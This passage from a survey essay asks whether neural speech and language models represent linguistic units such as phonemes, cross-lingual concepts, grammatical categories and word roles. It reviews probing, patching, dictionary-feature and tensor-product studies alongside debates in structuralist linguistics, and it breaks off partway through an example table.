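In an earlier study, *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023) examined the p that follows s, as in "spin", by comparing words such as "peak", "speak" and "beak". The plain [p] of "speak" sounds much like the first consonant of "beak", but in the usual analysis it belongs to the same phoneme as the [pʰ] of "peak". They trained two probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a label from a network's activations. The phonemic probe had to group "speak" with "peak", and the phonetic probe had to group it with "beak". They did the same for t and d and for k and g.

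A probe could classify the sounds correctly just by detecting the s before the p. To prevent this, Martin and colleagues added a third class of sounds that also follow an s and required the probe to distinguish all three classes. They also tested a HuBERT model trained on non-speech sounds and one with random weights.

Both probes were almost perfect on the HuBERT trained on speech, but this doesn't show that the model groups the sounds in either way. If the three consonants are the corners of a triangle, a straight line can separate any one from the other two, so a network that kept all three apart without grouping any two would pass both tests.

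Martin and colleagues then made the task harder by keeping only 16 principal components of the activations. In the early layers, the phonemic probe now did better than the phonetic one, as expected if the model had learned the phonemes of English. But it also did better on the untrained network with random weights. The researchers suspect that something else made the phonemic grouping easier, perhaps the pronunciation of the single speaker in their recordings, and conclude that such confounds complicate this kind of study.

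The labels are also debatable, because some phonologists group the p of "speak" with b. For them, the grouping that Martin and colleagues call phonetic would be the phonemic one.

Later work treats allophones as useful detail. *Leveraging Allophony in Self-Supervised Speech Models for Atypical Pronunciation Assessment* (2025) describes each phoneme as several clusters of activations, one for each kind of variant, rather than one cluster. The aim is to recognise unusual pronunciations by speakers with a speech disorder or a foreign accent. According to the paper, little research has examined how speech models capture allophones.

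### "Bays" and "base"

Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, took into account the difference between words, which self-supervised training leaves out. They studied the English ending that makes nouns plural and also marks verbs, as in "she runs". It is pronounced [z] after voiced sounds, as in "dogs", [s] after voiceless sounds, as in "cats", and [ɪz] after sounds like the sh in "dishes".

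One study compared wav2vec 2.0 with a "word probe", which keeps the directions in the model's activations that best distinguish words. Training the probe brings recordings of the same word closer together and pushes recordings of different words apart. A difference that never distinguishes words should matter less after this training, much as it does in a commutation test.

They tested both with analogies. For example, subtracting "shirt" from "shirts" and adding "cheese" should give something close to "cheeses". They ranked all 334,008 of their word recordings by closeness to the result, with 0 as the best rank. Random analogies gave an average rank of 94,306.

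In wav2vec 2.0 itself, the analogies worked far better than chance, but switching between nouns and verbs worsened the average rank by 34.7 places, compared with 7.1 in the word probe. The word probe was also less affected by which of the three pronunciations the words had. Gauthier and colleagues also tested false endings, as in "beside" and "besides", which only look like a word with and without the ending. The average rank worsened from 6.7 for real plurals to 76 for false ones in wav2vec 2.0, but only from 1 to 8.4 in the word probe.

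The word probe does not simply ignore the difference between [s] and [z], as the pair "bays" and "base" shows. Both words consist of "bay" and one more sound, [z] in "bays" and [s] in "base". Gauthier and colleagues took the difference between words such as "lip" and "lips", added it to "bay", and checked which of the two words the result was closer to. Across 35 such sets of words, it was nearly always closer to the word that follows the rule, and for most sets it was every time. Here that word is "bays", which ends in [z] even though "lips" adds an [s] to "lip".

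In this setting, [s] and [z] behave like variants of one unit. Gauthier and colleagues describe it as a regularity in how English words end, which spans levels that linguists keep separate. The unit isn't a phoneme, because English needs both sounds to distinguish "base" from "bays", and it isn't the plural ending, because the pattern extends to verbs and to words like "besides". The pattern resembles Hjelmslev's suspended commutation of s and z at the end of "cats".

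The result depends on looking for one pattern, a constant difference between pairs of words, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that this could mislead them in either direction. The word probe also learned from word labels, so it shows that one can obtain this grouping from wav2vec 2.0's activations, but not that wav2vec 2.0 uses it.

### From geometry to intervention

The studies of "speak" and "bays", like the analogies of Choi and colleagues, only measure how activations are arranged. They don't change activations to see what the network then does. The resynthesis experiment does change them, but a separate vocoder produces the sound, so the experiment shows what WavLM's activations contain but not how WavLM's own layers use them.

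In *Exploring How Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Phonological Representations*, Chen and Elsner (2023) intervened on two networks, one trained on English syllables and the other on French ones. French uses nasality to distinguish vowels, as in "beau" (beautiful) and "bon" (good). In English, a vowel becomes nasal only before a nasal consonant, as in "ban", so nasal and non-nasal vowels are allophones. Each network turned a list of random numbers into a short piece of audio, and training made the audio harder to distinguish from real speech. Chen and Elsner changed some of these numbers and used an automatic detector to check which sounds became nasal.

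In the English network, two of the 100 numbers strongly controlled whether the final consonant was nasal. None separately controlled whether the vowel was nasal, and nasal vowels appeared with nasal consonants. This fits the usual analysis of English, in which the vowel's nasality comes from the consonant. Chen and Elsner report that the French network encoded nasality differently. They also found that several numbers affected the same property, contrary to earlier claims that each property has its own number.

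This comparison comes closer to testing for phonemes than an experiment on one language can, but the training data offer a simpler explanation for the result. The French data included 1,031 syllables with a nasal vowel before a non-nasal consonant, and the English data included none, so the English network could learn to avoid such syllables without learning anything about meaning. It had learned how the sounds are distributed, which is the evidence for Trubetzkoy's third rule, but not which exchanges of sounds change a word.

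### Networks that receive phonemes as symbols

*IPA-CHILDES & G2P+* (2025) describes language models trained to predict the next phoneme in transcribed speech from phoneme symbols instead of sound. Most probes predicted distinctive features from the models' activations better than chance, even for a phoneme left out of the probe's training. The difference between vowels and consonants was detectable in every language. These models had no information about pronunciation, so the order of the phonemes alone must carry some of the distinctions that phonologists describe in phonetic terms.

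Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* and also ran ablations. Their network takes in a word as a sequence of phoneme symbols and reproduces the sequence. It learned 30,000 English words perfectly and repeated 97.25% of invented words such as "quab". When they measured the distances between its activations for the 39 phonemes, they found that vowels and consonants formed two separate groups. Among the consonants, the largest distances were associated with differences in manner of articulation, such as that between p, which stops the air, and f, which lets it through with friction.

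They then set one neuron at a time to zero, which gave 128 damaged networks. Most of these made errors on fewer than 20% of the test words. Without neuron 49, however, the network failed on up to 80% of both real and invented words. It stopped too early and left off the ends of words, especially long ones, rather than confusing particular phonemes. The neuron seems to help the network keep going until the word is complete.

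The distances describe how the phonemes are arranged, but Dager and colleagues didn't alter that arrangement to see which errors would follow. The ablations show that neuron 49 is necessary, but not for any one phoneme. Because the network receives phonemes as input, neither result shows whether a network can find them in speech.

### Exchanging one language for another

The clearest intervention so far swaps the language represented in an activation and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. In *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026) studied two models that transcribe speech as phonemes and one that turns phonemes into speech. They found that the models make systematic errors when a speaker switches languages. In a French sentence that ends in English, for example, a model may transcribe the r of "right" as a French r. When a recording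 contained both languages, the models' success on phonemes that only one of the languages has fell by 32% to 79%, while their success on phonemes common to both fell much less.

Yanuka and colleagues traced these errors to a small part of the activation. They averaged a model's activations over recordings in each of 16 languages. The differences between these averages span a subspace of 15 dimensions, less than 2% of the total. They then took recordings in one language, A, and replaced the part of each activation inside this subspace with the average for another language, B.

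The two transcription models lost 86% to 88% of their success on phonemes that language A has and language B lacks. Their success on shared phonemes fell only a quarter to a third as much. Changing a random subspace of the same size by the same amount made little difference. The models also began to produce phonemes that only language B has, which rarely happened when the replacement came from a third language.

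Yanuka and colleagues also examined phonemes that some of the target languages have and others lack, a comparison that bears directly on the difference between phones and phonemes. When the target language lacked such a phoneme, the odds of transcribing it correctly fell by an extra factor of 9.8 in one model and 11.5 in the other. Purely phonetic information would not produce this pattern. The models' treatment of a sound depended on the system of the target language, as one would expect from Saussure's notion of value.

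When a speaker switched languages, the phoneme that replaced the original was usually not the closest one in the other language. Measured in distinctive features, it was three to four times as far from the original as the closest one was. The errors are therefore unlikely to be only different symbols for similar sounds. The models also weren't simply assigning each sound to the closest phoneme of the other language.

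The two transcription models were also trained on about 17,000 hours of speech with phonemic transcriptions. The transcriptions already contained each language's phonemes, so the models had to reproduce these divisions, not discover them. Choi and colleagues likewise found that further training on transcriptions made their analogies more successful in nearly every layer of a multilingual model. Yanuka and colleagues show that a network can use phonemic information and that its choice of phonemes depends on a separate representation of the language, which can be swapped for another. But they swapped representations of whole languages, so their experiment doesn't identify which part of an activation represents any single phoneme.

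## Do language models represent words, roles and concepts as units?

A language model receives text already divided into tokens, so it doesn't have to find the divisions itself. Its training task also resembles a linguist's exercise, because predicting the next word requires scoring every word that could fill that position. *Language Models and the Paradigmatic Axis* (Mickus, 2024) argues that language models are therefore models of paradigmatic relations, which are the relations between alternatives for the same slot.

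A model estimates p(t | c), the probability of a term t in a context c. Several words could fill the blank in "On ___, the office is open from 9AM through 5PM", so a good model can't give all its probability to the one the writer chose. The context restricts the choice, so most of the probability should go to the days of the week and hardly any to words like "the". The result is a ranking of words that are mostly absent from the text, which is close to what Hjelmslev meant by a paradigm. On this account, syntagmatic relations with the surrounding words narrow the paradigm, but the model receives those words as input and doesn't have to predict them.

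The American linguist Zellig Harris grouped interchangeable words into classes using only their contexts, and a word either belonged to a class or didn't. Mickus notes that in a language model, membership is instead a matter of degree.

The ranking shows which words could be exchanged, but not whether exchanging them changes the meaning. "Sofa" and "couch" may have similar probabilities in one sentence, and "Monday" and "Tuesday" may in another, but only swapping the days changes what is said. The argument also concerns the model's output. A network could produce a perfect paradigm without having a separate unit for any of its members, so answering the question about units requires evidence from inside the network.

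### One concept in several languages

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) asked in *Separating Tongue from Thought* whether a model represents a word's meaning separately from its language. They used activation patching on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. Each prompt gave five example word translations, then a word to translate. In one pair of prompts, the source run translated the German word for "book" into Italian, and the base run translated the French word for "lemon" into Chinese.

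They copied the activation at the last token of the prompt from the source run into the base run, one layer at a time. Over 200 such pairs, the favoured answer depended on the layer:

| Layer of the patch | Favoured answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese, as without the patch |
| 12 to about 16 | "lemon" in Italian ("limone") |
| about 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian ("libro") |

In the middle layers, the patch changed the language of the answer but not the concept. There, the last token already carries the output language but not yet the meaning of the word. In the later layers it carries both, so the patch transfers the whole answer.

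To change the concept without changing the language, Dumas and colleagues had to patch a different token. They replaced the activation at the last token of the French word for "lemon" with the one at the last token of the German word for "book". They did this in the chosen layer and all later layers, because the concept builds up at the last token over several layers. When the replacement started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model favoured the Chinese word for "book".

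Concept and output language can therefore vary independently in this task. But the two successful exchanges took place at different tokens, so they don't show that one activation contains separate parts for the concept and the output language.

They also leave open whether the concept is tied to the language of the word being translated. The model might have one representation of "book" and a way to express it in each output language. Or it might have a German "book", a Dutch "book" and so on, with a separate way to translate between each pair of languages. Both arrangements would allow the exchange of "lemon" for "book".

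To choose between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the representations of a concept over several languages, which tests whether the representation is invariant to language. As a simplified example, suppose an activation has one number for the concept and another for the language. German "Buch" might be (4, 1) and Dutch "boek" (4, −1). Their average is (4, 0), which still has the value 4 for "book". Now suppose the concept has a different position in each language, with (4, 0) for "Buch" and (0, 4) for "boek". The average is (2, 2), which matches neither and might match some other word. Replacing a single language's version with the average should therefore change nothing if the concept is independent of language, but should disrupt the model's output if it isn't.

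The experiment averaged over five source prompts, with words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The probability of the correct Chinese word rose above its value with a single source prompt. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages gave no such improvement, so the gain came from combining languages, not just prompts. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote. They found the same improvement in five other models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

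The check is good evidence against language-specific concepts, but it doesn't rule them out. If the later layers respond roughly linearly, the average of five language-specific versions could still produce the Chinese word, with each version contributing a fifth of the effect. The result does rule out the kind of interference between languages that Dumas and colleagues expected from separate concepts.

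The averaged activation was also usable outside the translation prompts it came from. When Dumas and colleagues inserted it in place of a word that the model had to define, the model defined the inserted concept. On an automatic measure of similarity, these definitions were as close to dictionary definitions as those the model gave when prompted with the word itself, or slightly closer.

These concepts were all simple, and Dumas and colleagues did not test words that lack a counterpart elsewhere, such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. The scoring also hides the differences that interested Saussure. For the concept "shop", they counted the French words "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique" as correct and added their probabilities. A model that treated the three as different units could get the same score as one that treated them as variants. The experiment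 therefore supports a shared core of meaning for words that translate easily, but gives little evidence about pairs like "mouton" and "sheep", which divide up meaning differently.

### Number, gender and tense

A grammatical category such as the plural usually appears as an ending or a change in another word, unlike a concept such as "book", which has its own word. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for such categories in Llama 3 8B, which was trained mainly on English, and Aya 23 8B, which was designed for 23 languages. They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of each model, using mostly English text.

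For each category and language, they also trained a probe to predict the category from the model's activations. They then used attribution patching to find the 32 dictionary features with the largest estimated effect on each probe. The sets for different languages overlapped by up to 50%, measured as the number of shared dictionary features divided by the number that appear in at least one set. For two languages, that would mean sharing about 21 of the 32. One dictionary feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark gender.

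Ablation confirmed that the probes depended on the shared dictionary features. Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages reduced the probes' average accuracy for Llama 3 to 61%, which Brinkmann and colleagues describe as close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%. The probes therefore relied mainly on a small set of features across languages. This suggests broader sharing than the two-language threshold requires, since a feature shared only by French and Spanish would meet it.

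The categories partly overlapped. Different categories shared 13.9% of their multilingual dictionary features on average, but masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6%. Brinkmann and colleagues note that many languages mark both on the same word, as French does in "il" (he). An exchange test in French separates them easily, because "il" contrasts with "elle" (she) in gender and with "ils" (they) in number. The model's dictionary features separated them less clearly, perhaps because the autoencoder learns from what occurs together and not from such contrasts.

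These ablations show which dictionary features the probes depend on, but not whether the model uses them. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also changed the strengths of the features while the models translated between languages, and report that this changed number, gender or tense in the output with few side effects. This is a better test because it measures the model's own output. But the inserted strengths could be far outside the range that occurs in practice, so the intervention can show that a dictionary feature controls the plural without showing that the plural is one of the values normally exchanged there.

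### Editing the input

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) worked in the other direction, changing the sentence and checking whether the activation changed, much as in Hjelmslev's test from content to expression. They chose 145 linguistic phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, ranging from the past tense to politeness. For each, they wrote 50 sentences that contained it and 50 copies minimally edited to remove it. They compared the dictionary features of Llama 3.1 8B on each pair.

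They counted a dictionary feature as "on" if its strength was at least its median over the whole collection, and calculated two scores:

sufficiency = share of pairs where it is on in the original, among pairs where it is off in the edited copy

necessity = share of pairs where it is off in the edited copy, among pairs where it is on in the original

Suppose a dictionary feature is off in 40 of the 50 edited copies, and on in the originals of 32 of those 40. Its sufficiency is 32 / 40 = 0.80. If it is on in 38 originals in total, its necessity is 32 / 38 = 0.84. For English syntax, the dictionary features that Jing and colleagues selected averaged 0.79 for sufficiency and 0.87 for necessity. The lowest averages were for Chinese morphology (the forms of words), at 0.61 and 0.70.

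Most of these, like the pairs in BLiMP, are minimal pairs only in a looser sense. Jing and colleagues wanted each edit to keep the sentence's meaning, as when a passive becomes active, but some edits delete something, such as the comparison in "Her eyes shine like stars", and others produce an error, such as "these book". The scores therefore measure how well a dictionary feature detects a phenomenon, but not whether it separates two alternatives.

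Intervening on the selected dictionary features gave weaker results. They set the features' strength to 10 or 0, let the model write, and had GPT-4o judge whether the phenomenon had become more or less prominent. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen features from the same layer. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the intervention had the intended effect, with the random comparison in brackets.

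| Phenomenon | Strength set to 10 | Strength set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12 (4) | 48 (44) |
| Linking verb | 52 (24) | 48 (40) |
| Causality | 32 (20) | 40 (36) |
| Simile | 72 (52) | 48 (52) |
| Politeness | 60 (32) | 44 (20) |

Jing and colleagues conclude that all the phenomena they tested show clear causal effects. The evidence is stronger for raising the strengths of the dictionary features than for removing them. Removing those for the past tense made a 4-point difference, which is only two of 50 trials, and removing those for simile had less effect than removing features at random. Jing and colleagues suggest that several dictionary features control one phenomenon, so others compensate when one is removed. Because of this redundancy, a reliable detector of the past tense need not be the model's unit for it.

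### Binding words to roles

A model also has to represent how its units are arranged. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so a network that just added up one list of numbers per word would give both sentences the same activation. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a solution that Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's writers, introduced in 1987. It divides a structure into fillers, which are its elements, and roles, which are their positions. In "cats chase dogs", the filler "cats" has the role of subject and "dogs" has the role of object. A tensor product representation combines them like this:

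activation ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the list of numbers for a filler and rᵢ is the list for its role. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, and Σ adds up the results for all the filler-role pairs. W is a table of weights that converts the total into an activation of the right length, and b is a fixed offset.

For a small example, leave out the verb and let "cats" be (2, 1), "dogs" (1, 3), subject (1, 1) and object (1, −1). Then:

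cats as subject: (2 × 1, 2 × 1, 1 × 1, 1 × 1) = (2, 2, 1, 1)

dogs as object: (1 × 1, 1 × −1, 3 × 1, 3 × −1) = (1, −1, 3, −3)

total: (3, 1, 4, −2)

If the dogs chase the cats, the total is (3, −1, 4, 2). Adding the two words without roles would have given (3, 4) in both cases. The roles also let us recover the words. Half the sum of each pair of numbers in the first total gives (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 and (4 − 2) / 2 = 1, which is "cats", the subject. Half the difference gives (1, 3), which is "dogs". Each number in the total depends on both the subject and the object, and W usually mixes the numbers further.

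### The replacement test

Networks don't contain this formula, but their activations could still have the structure it describes. McCoy and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. Choose the fillers and a scheme for assigning roles, such as counting positions from the left.
2. Train the filler lists, the role lists, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's activations.
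3. Run the network on new inputs, but replace its activations with the formula's output.
4. Count how often the network still gives the right answer.

This is an invariance check on the whole representation, because the replacement should make no difference if the proposed structure is right.

McCoy and colleagues began with small networks that copied, reversed, interleaved or alphabetically sorted lists of up to six letters, and tested four kinds of network on each task. With roles that counted a letter's position from both ends, average accuracy after the replacement was at least 97% for every combination of network and task. When they gave all letters the same role, the replacement worked poorly except in the sorting networks, where the original order doesn't matter. Defining each letter's role by its two neighbours always worked less well than counting from both ends, even though it gave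 729 roles instead of 21.

The researchers then tested GPT-OSS-20b, an openly available language model from OpenAI, on six tasks: doing arithmetic, solving syllogisms, predicting the output of computer code, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. They replaced the activations in every layer for every token that could differ between problems. With the best scheme of roles, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's on all six tasks.

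In that scheme, the activation at each token represents that token and all the tokens before it. Each role combines two positions, that of the represented token and that of the token whose activation represents it. In "The tall poet helped the spy", for example, the activation at "poet" represents "tall" as an adjective of the subject, seen from the subject noun. The activation at "spy" also represents "tall", but in a different role. Schemes in which each activation represented only its own token did less well, so the activation at a token seems to combine several pairs of tokens and roles.

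A successful replacement shows that the formula supplies what the network needs, but as McCoy and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the network's own activations contain everything in the formula. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's activation at the final full stop. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, this network reconstructed 71% of complex sentences correctly from the real activations and 96% from the formula's approximations. They take this to mean that the model represents the structure imperfectly and the formula cleans it up. But the formula receives the correct words and roles as input, so it may restore information that the real activation has lost.

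### Moving an adjective

If the formula is right, an experimenter can change one part of a structure by subtracting one pair and adding another:

new activation = old activation − (polite as adjective of the object) + (polite as adjective of the subject)

The two pairs come from the trained formula rather than from a run on another sentence. This avoids a problem with ordinary patching, which also copies whatever else the source run contains. After this edit to "The economists stopped the polite tourists", GPT-OSS should respond as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

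McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples each, and the model gave the intended answer in 90.3% of cases on average. In the present-tense task, moving an adjective from the object to the subject succeeded in 98% of cases, compared with 89% for a phrase such as "near the editor". Moving a relative clause succeeded in 96%, even though it could also require changing a verb from singular to plural.

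These edits changed the activations at several tokens, because the activation at each token also represents earlier tokens. When the researchers edited only the activation at the word's own token, replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to another role worked much less often. So a word's identity is represented mostly at its own token, while its role is spread over the tokens that follow.

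Moving "polite" to another role also moves it to another place in the sentence, so the edit might change only the order of the words. McCoy and colleagues designed pairs of sentences to separate the two:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

In both sentences, an edit can move "popular" from "tutor" to "librarian", taking the adjective from fifth to eighth place. The grammatical change differs, because "librarian" is the object in one sentence and part of a phrase describing the object in the other. Each edit should work in either sentence if the edits concern only word order, but only in its own sentence if they concern grammatical structure.

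The table gives the range of success rates for moving adjectives in both directions, in sentences with a phrase like "behind the tutor" or a relative clause like "who the professor stops".

| Sentences and task | Edit made for the sentence | Edit made for its partner |
|---|---|---|
| With a phrase, passive task | 94–100% | 0–3% |
| With a phrase, present-tense task | 100% | 0–7% |
| With a relative clause, passive task | 99–100% | 0–53% |
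| With a relative clause, present-tense task | 98–100% | 4–61% |

If two edits can replace each other, they are variants of one unit. With phrases, the edits could almost never replace each other, which is strong evidence that GPT-OSS distinguishes the grammatical roles. But with relative clauses, some edits worked in the wrong sentence about half the time, so these roles are either less distinct or partly mixed with word order.

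Word order also matters more at some tokens than at others. McCoy and colleagues examined the full stops after complex sentences in seven language models and found that roles based on linear position fitted much better than grammatical roles. A single model may therefore use different roles for different purposes.

### New combinations

The formula could also succeed by memorising. With enough numbers for each filler and role, it can learn an unrelated pattern for every pair, such as one for "doctor as subject" and another for "doctor as object". Only the pairs would then be units, not "doctor" or "subject" themselves.

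McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some pairs while they trained the formula. For example, the training data might include "doctor" as an object and other nouns as subjects, but never "doctor" as a subject. They then tested the formula on sentences with the missing pairs. If the network had stored each pair separately, the formula could not predict the new ones. At best, it could put the known words in their places and order the rest at random. Three unknown pairs have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, so it would be right one time in six.

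This reasoning was checked on two artificial networks. One combined fillers and roles systematically, and the other had a random pattern for each filler-role pair. The formula fitted both networks well on familiar pairs, but it fitted new pairs only in the systematic network. A good fit on familiar pairs is therefore no evidence that a network has separate units for words and roles.

The formula did much better than guessing for almost all the real networks. In GPT-OSS, it did so in every task except arithmetic. In a preliminary test with two withheld pairs, where guessing would be right half the time, accuracy was 94% for syllogisms, 100% for code and the three language tasks, and 43% for arithmetic. The formula was trained with a penalty for using more numbers than it needed. Without that penalty, its accuracy on new combinations was zero for the full stops of three models.

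This is the strongest evidence here that words and roles are units, since a useful division should allow predictions about combinations outside the original list. But McCoy and colleagues withheld the pairs only from the formula. GPT-OSS's training data presumably included nouns like "doctor" as both subject and object. Earlier research found that networks often make errors when a word that appeared only as a subject in training is used as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop systematic representations only for the combinations it has encountered.

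### Paradigms and chains

Fillers and roles roughly resemble what linguists call paradigmatic and syntagmatic relations. The fillers that can take the same role form a paradigm, as "cats" and "dogs" do in the role of subject. Roles describe how the elements of one sentence fit together, which is a syntagmatic relation. This comparison is an interpretation, not one of McCoy and colleagues' findings.

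Syntagmatic relations hold between elements, such as an adjective and its noun, whereas a role is often just a slot. The most literal version of the linguist's idea would define an element's role by the elements beside it. McCoy and colleagues tried this with the neighbours of letters and with the preceding word in a list, and both schemes fitted worse than roles based on position alone. The roles that worked best in GPT-OSS come closer to the idea, because each relates two positions in the sentence.

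A commutation test keeps the slot fixed and exchanges the filler. Moving "polite" from the object to the subject exchanges the role instead, so subject and object are also alternatives within a paradigm.

### Who chose the roles?

McCoy and colleagues chose the fillers and roles themselves in every experiment. For GPT-OSS, they wrote a set of rules for each task, based on their knowledge of the domain. In arithmetic, for instance, a number's role includes its position, whether it is negative and which operators come before it. Some of them had let the formula learn its own roles in earlier work on smaller networks, but here they chose roles by hand to concentrate on how networks represent structure rather than which structure they represent.

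That choice limits what we can conclude from the results about particular roles. If a network uses only positions from the left, a formula with positions from both ends can still fit it perfectly by ignoring the extra information. McCoy and colleagues suggest removing distinctions from a successful scheme until its accuracy falls, but they did not do this. In the three language tasks, roles based on word order fitted almost as well as grammatical ones. Only the paired edits gave a clear reason to prefer grammatical roles, and only in two of the tasks. The researchers also used the same roles in all 25 layers, although different layers probably represent different things.

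The formula describes activations but doesn't explain how a network produces them, since language models don't usually contain a step that multiplies fillers by roles. It also doesn't explain how later layers use the activations or how training leads to them. Several other proposed ways of binding elements to positions are special cases of the formula, so a good fit doesn't show which of them a network uses.

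## Does passing the test show that a unit is real and unique?

When a unit passes an exchange test, a different division of the same activations may pass it too. Linguists had the same problem with phonemes. Chao (1934) argued in *The Non-uniqueness of Phonemic Solutions of Phonetic Systems* that a linguist can usually reduce the sounds of a language to phonemes in more than one way. He described the competing solutions as "not simply correct or incorrect", only good or bad for various purposes.

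Mandarin is the best-known case. The consonants written j, q and x in Pinyin occur only before vowels like those in French "si" and "tu", or the matching glides. Three other sets of consonants (g, k, h; z, c, s; and zh, ch, sh) never occur there. Under Trubetzkoy's third rule, j, q and x could therefore be variants of any of these sets. A linguist could also count them as separate phonemes, as Pinyin does. Exchanging sounds cannot settle the choice, because j, q and x never occur in the same position as the other consonants.

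Fu (1982), in *"Non-uniqueness" Dies Hard*, applied newer ideas to the Mandarin case, including a measure for choosing the simplest description. These ideas appeared to give different results, and Fu concluded that Chao's problem was still unresolved. Haspelmath (2024), in *The unsolved non-uniqueness problem and the dilemma of theoretical p-linguistics*, also calls it unsolved, but adds that it is a problem only for linguists who assume there is one true analysis.

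Inventories can also differ in how they divide a sound. One analysis gives standard southern British English 20 vowel phonemes. Another needs only about seven because it treats long vowels and diphthongs as sequences of two short vowels, so that "palm" contains the same vowel twice. Both analyses capture the same contrasts between words but use different elements to express them.

### Useful fictions

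Some linguists concluded that phonemes are not real. According to Dresher, the American linguist W. Freeman Twaddell decided in 1935 that the phoneme was a useful fiction. Phoneticians had found no acoustic property present in every instance of a phoneme, and Twaddell thought that claims about mental units were untestable. Dresher says that most linguists since the 1950s have instead taken the realist view that a unit must be real at some level if an adequate account of a language needs it.

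This is a good argument for having phonemes at all, but not for choosing one inventory over another. If several inventories of Mandarin consonants work equally well, an adequate account could use any of them. Charles Hockett, another American linguist, believed that a language has its structure whether or not anyone studies it. His test of a correct analysis was whether it could predict new sentences. Experimenters can apply a similar test to networks by trying a proposed unit on inputs that weren't used to find it.

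### A pathway the model doesn't normally use

An exchange inside a network can also succeed by activating something that the network was not using. Makelov, Lange and Nanda explain how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its activation is (1, 0) in the source run and (−1, 0) in the base run. Neuron 1 distinguishes the two inputs perfectly but has no effect on the later layers. Neuron 2 is 0 in both runs, but each unit of its activation would add 3 to the logit difference.

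| Copied into the base run | New activation | Change in the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The component along (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 3 |

For the last row, the direction has a share of about 0.71 on each neuron. The amount along it is about 0.71 in the source run and −0.71 in the base run, a difference of about 1.41. Adding 1.41 times the direction to the base activation gives (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). Neuron 2 is now 1, a value it had in neither run, and the answer changes.

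In the paper's terms, neuron 1 is a disconnected direction and neuron 2 is a dormant one. The direction (1, 1) combines the two, so it differs between the runs because of neuron 1 and affects the output because of neuron 2. An experimenter who tested only this direction would conclude that the network stored the distinction there and used it. DAS is likely to find such directions, because its training rewards any direction that produces the expected answer when exchanged.

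This can happen in real networks. In GPT-2 small, each feed-forward module computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its internal activations have no effect on anything later. Some of those dimensions are likely to vary with the property under study.

Makelov and colleagues found an example in the indirect-object task. DAS identified a direction inside a feed-forward module that seemed to encode the position of a name, although the module as a whole contributed almost nothing to the task. They also used DAS to find a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and further experiments on the mechanism supported that direction. So DAS can succeed, but a large effect on the output doesn't show whether it has.

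The same arithmetic may explain why researchers can change a fact that a model recalls by slightly editing one layer's weights, even when that layer doesn't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that patching a single direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit, so the edit may work by activating a dormant pathway.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that some intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions under this definition, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

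Changing the example shows how a sensible explanation could fail the test. Suppose neuron 1 stores a variable x, neuron 2 stores −x, and the later layers add them. If x is −1 in the base run and 1 in the source run, the activations are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the sum is 0 in both. Copying only neuron 1 from the source run into the base run gives (1, 1), with a sum of 2, so the output changes.

Neuron 1 clearly stores x, but its direction is also an equal mixture of a disconnected direction, (1, −1), which the later layers ignore, and a dormant one, (1, 1), along which the runs don't differ. The same was true in the previous example, because both examples describe the same network, with axes rotated by 45 degrees.

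Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this second description, in which two parts of the activation carry the variable and their effects cancel. They consider it implausible as a general account. Their results suggest that such a pair exists in nearly every feed-forward module between two components that pass information through the residual stream, and it would be strange for a network to contain so many pairs whose effects cancel.

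Exchanging directions can't settle which description is right, since both describe the same numbers. Under either description, replacing the whole activation leaves the output unchanged. The successful exchange shows what the later layers would do with an activation they don't normally receive. It isn't evidence that the model uses this module to distinguish the two inputs. A study that makes that claim should also report the effect of replacing the whole activation. If that replacement has no effect, the claim that there are two cancelling parts needs other evidence.

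### When almost any program fits

Causal abstraction was meant to make the test stricter by comparing a network with a program. The test is less strict when the experimenter may map the program's variables to the network in more ways. DAS allows only rotations of the activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without the restriction, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, one can map any neural network to any algorithm.

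For example, suppose a network decides whether two bits, a and b, are the same or different. It has a single hidden number and answers "different" if that number is above 0.5.

| a and b | Hidden number | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.1 | same |
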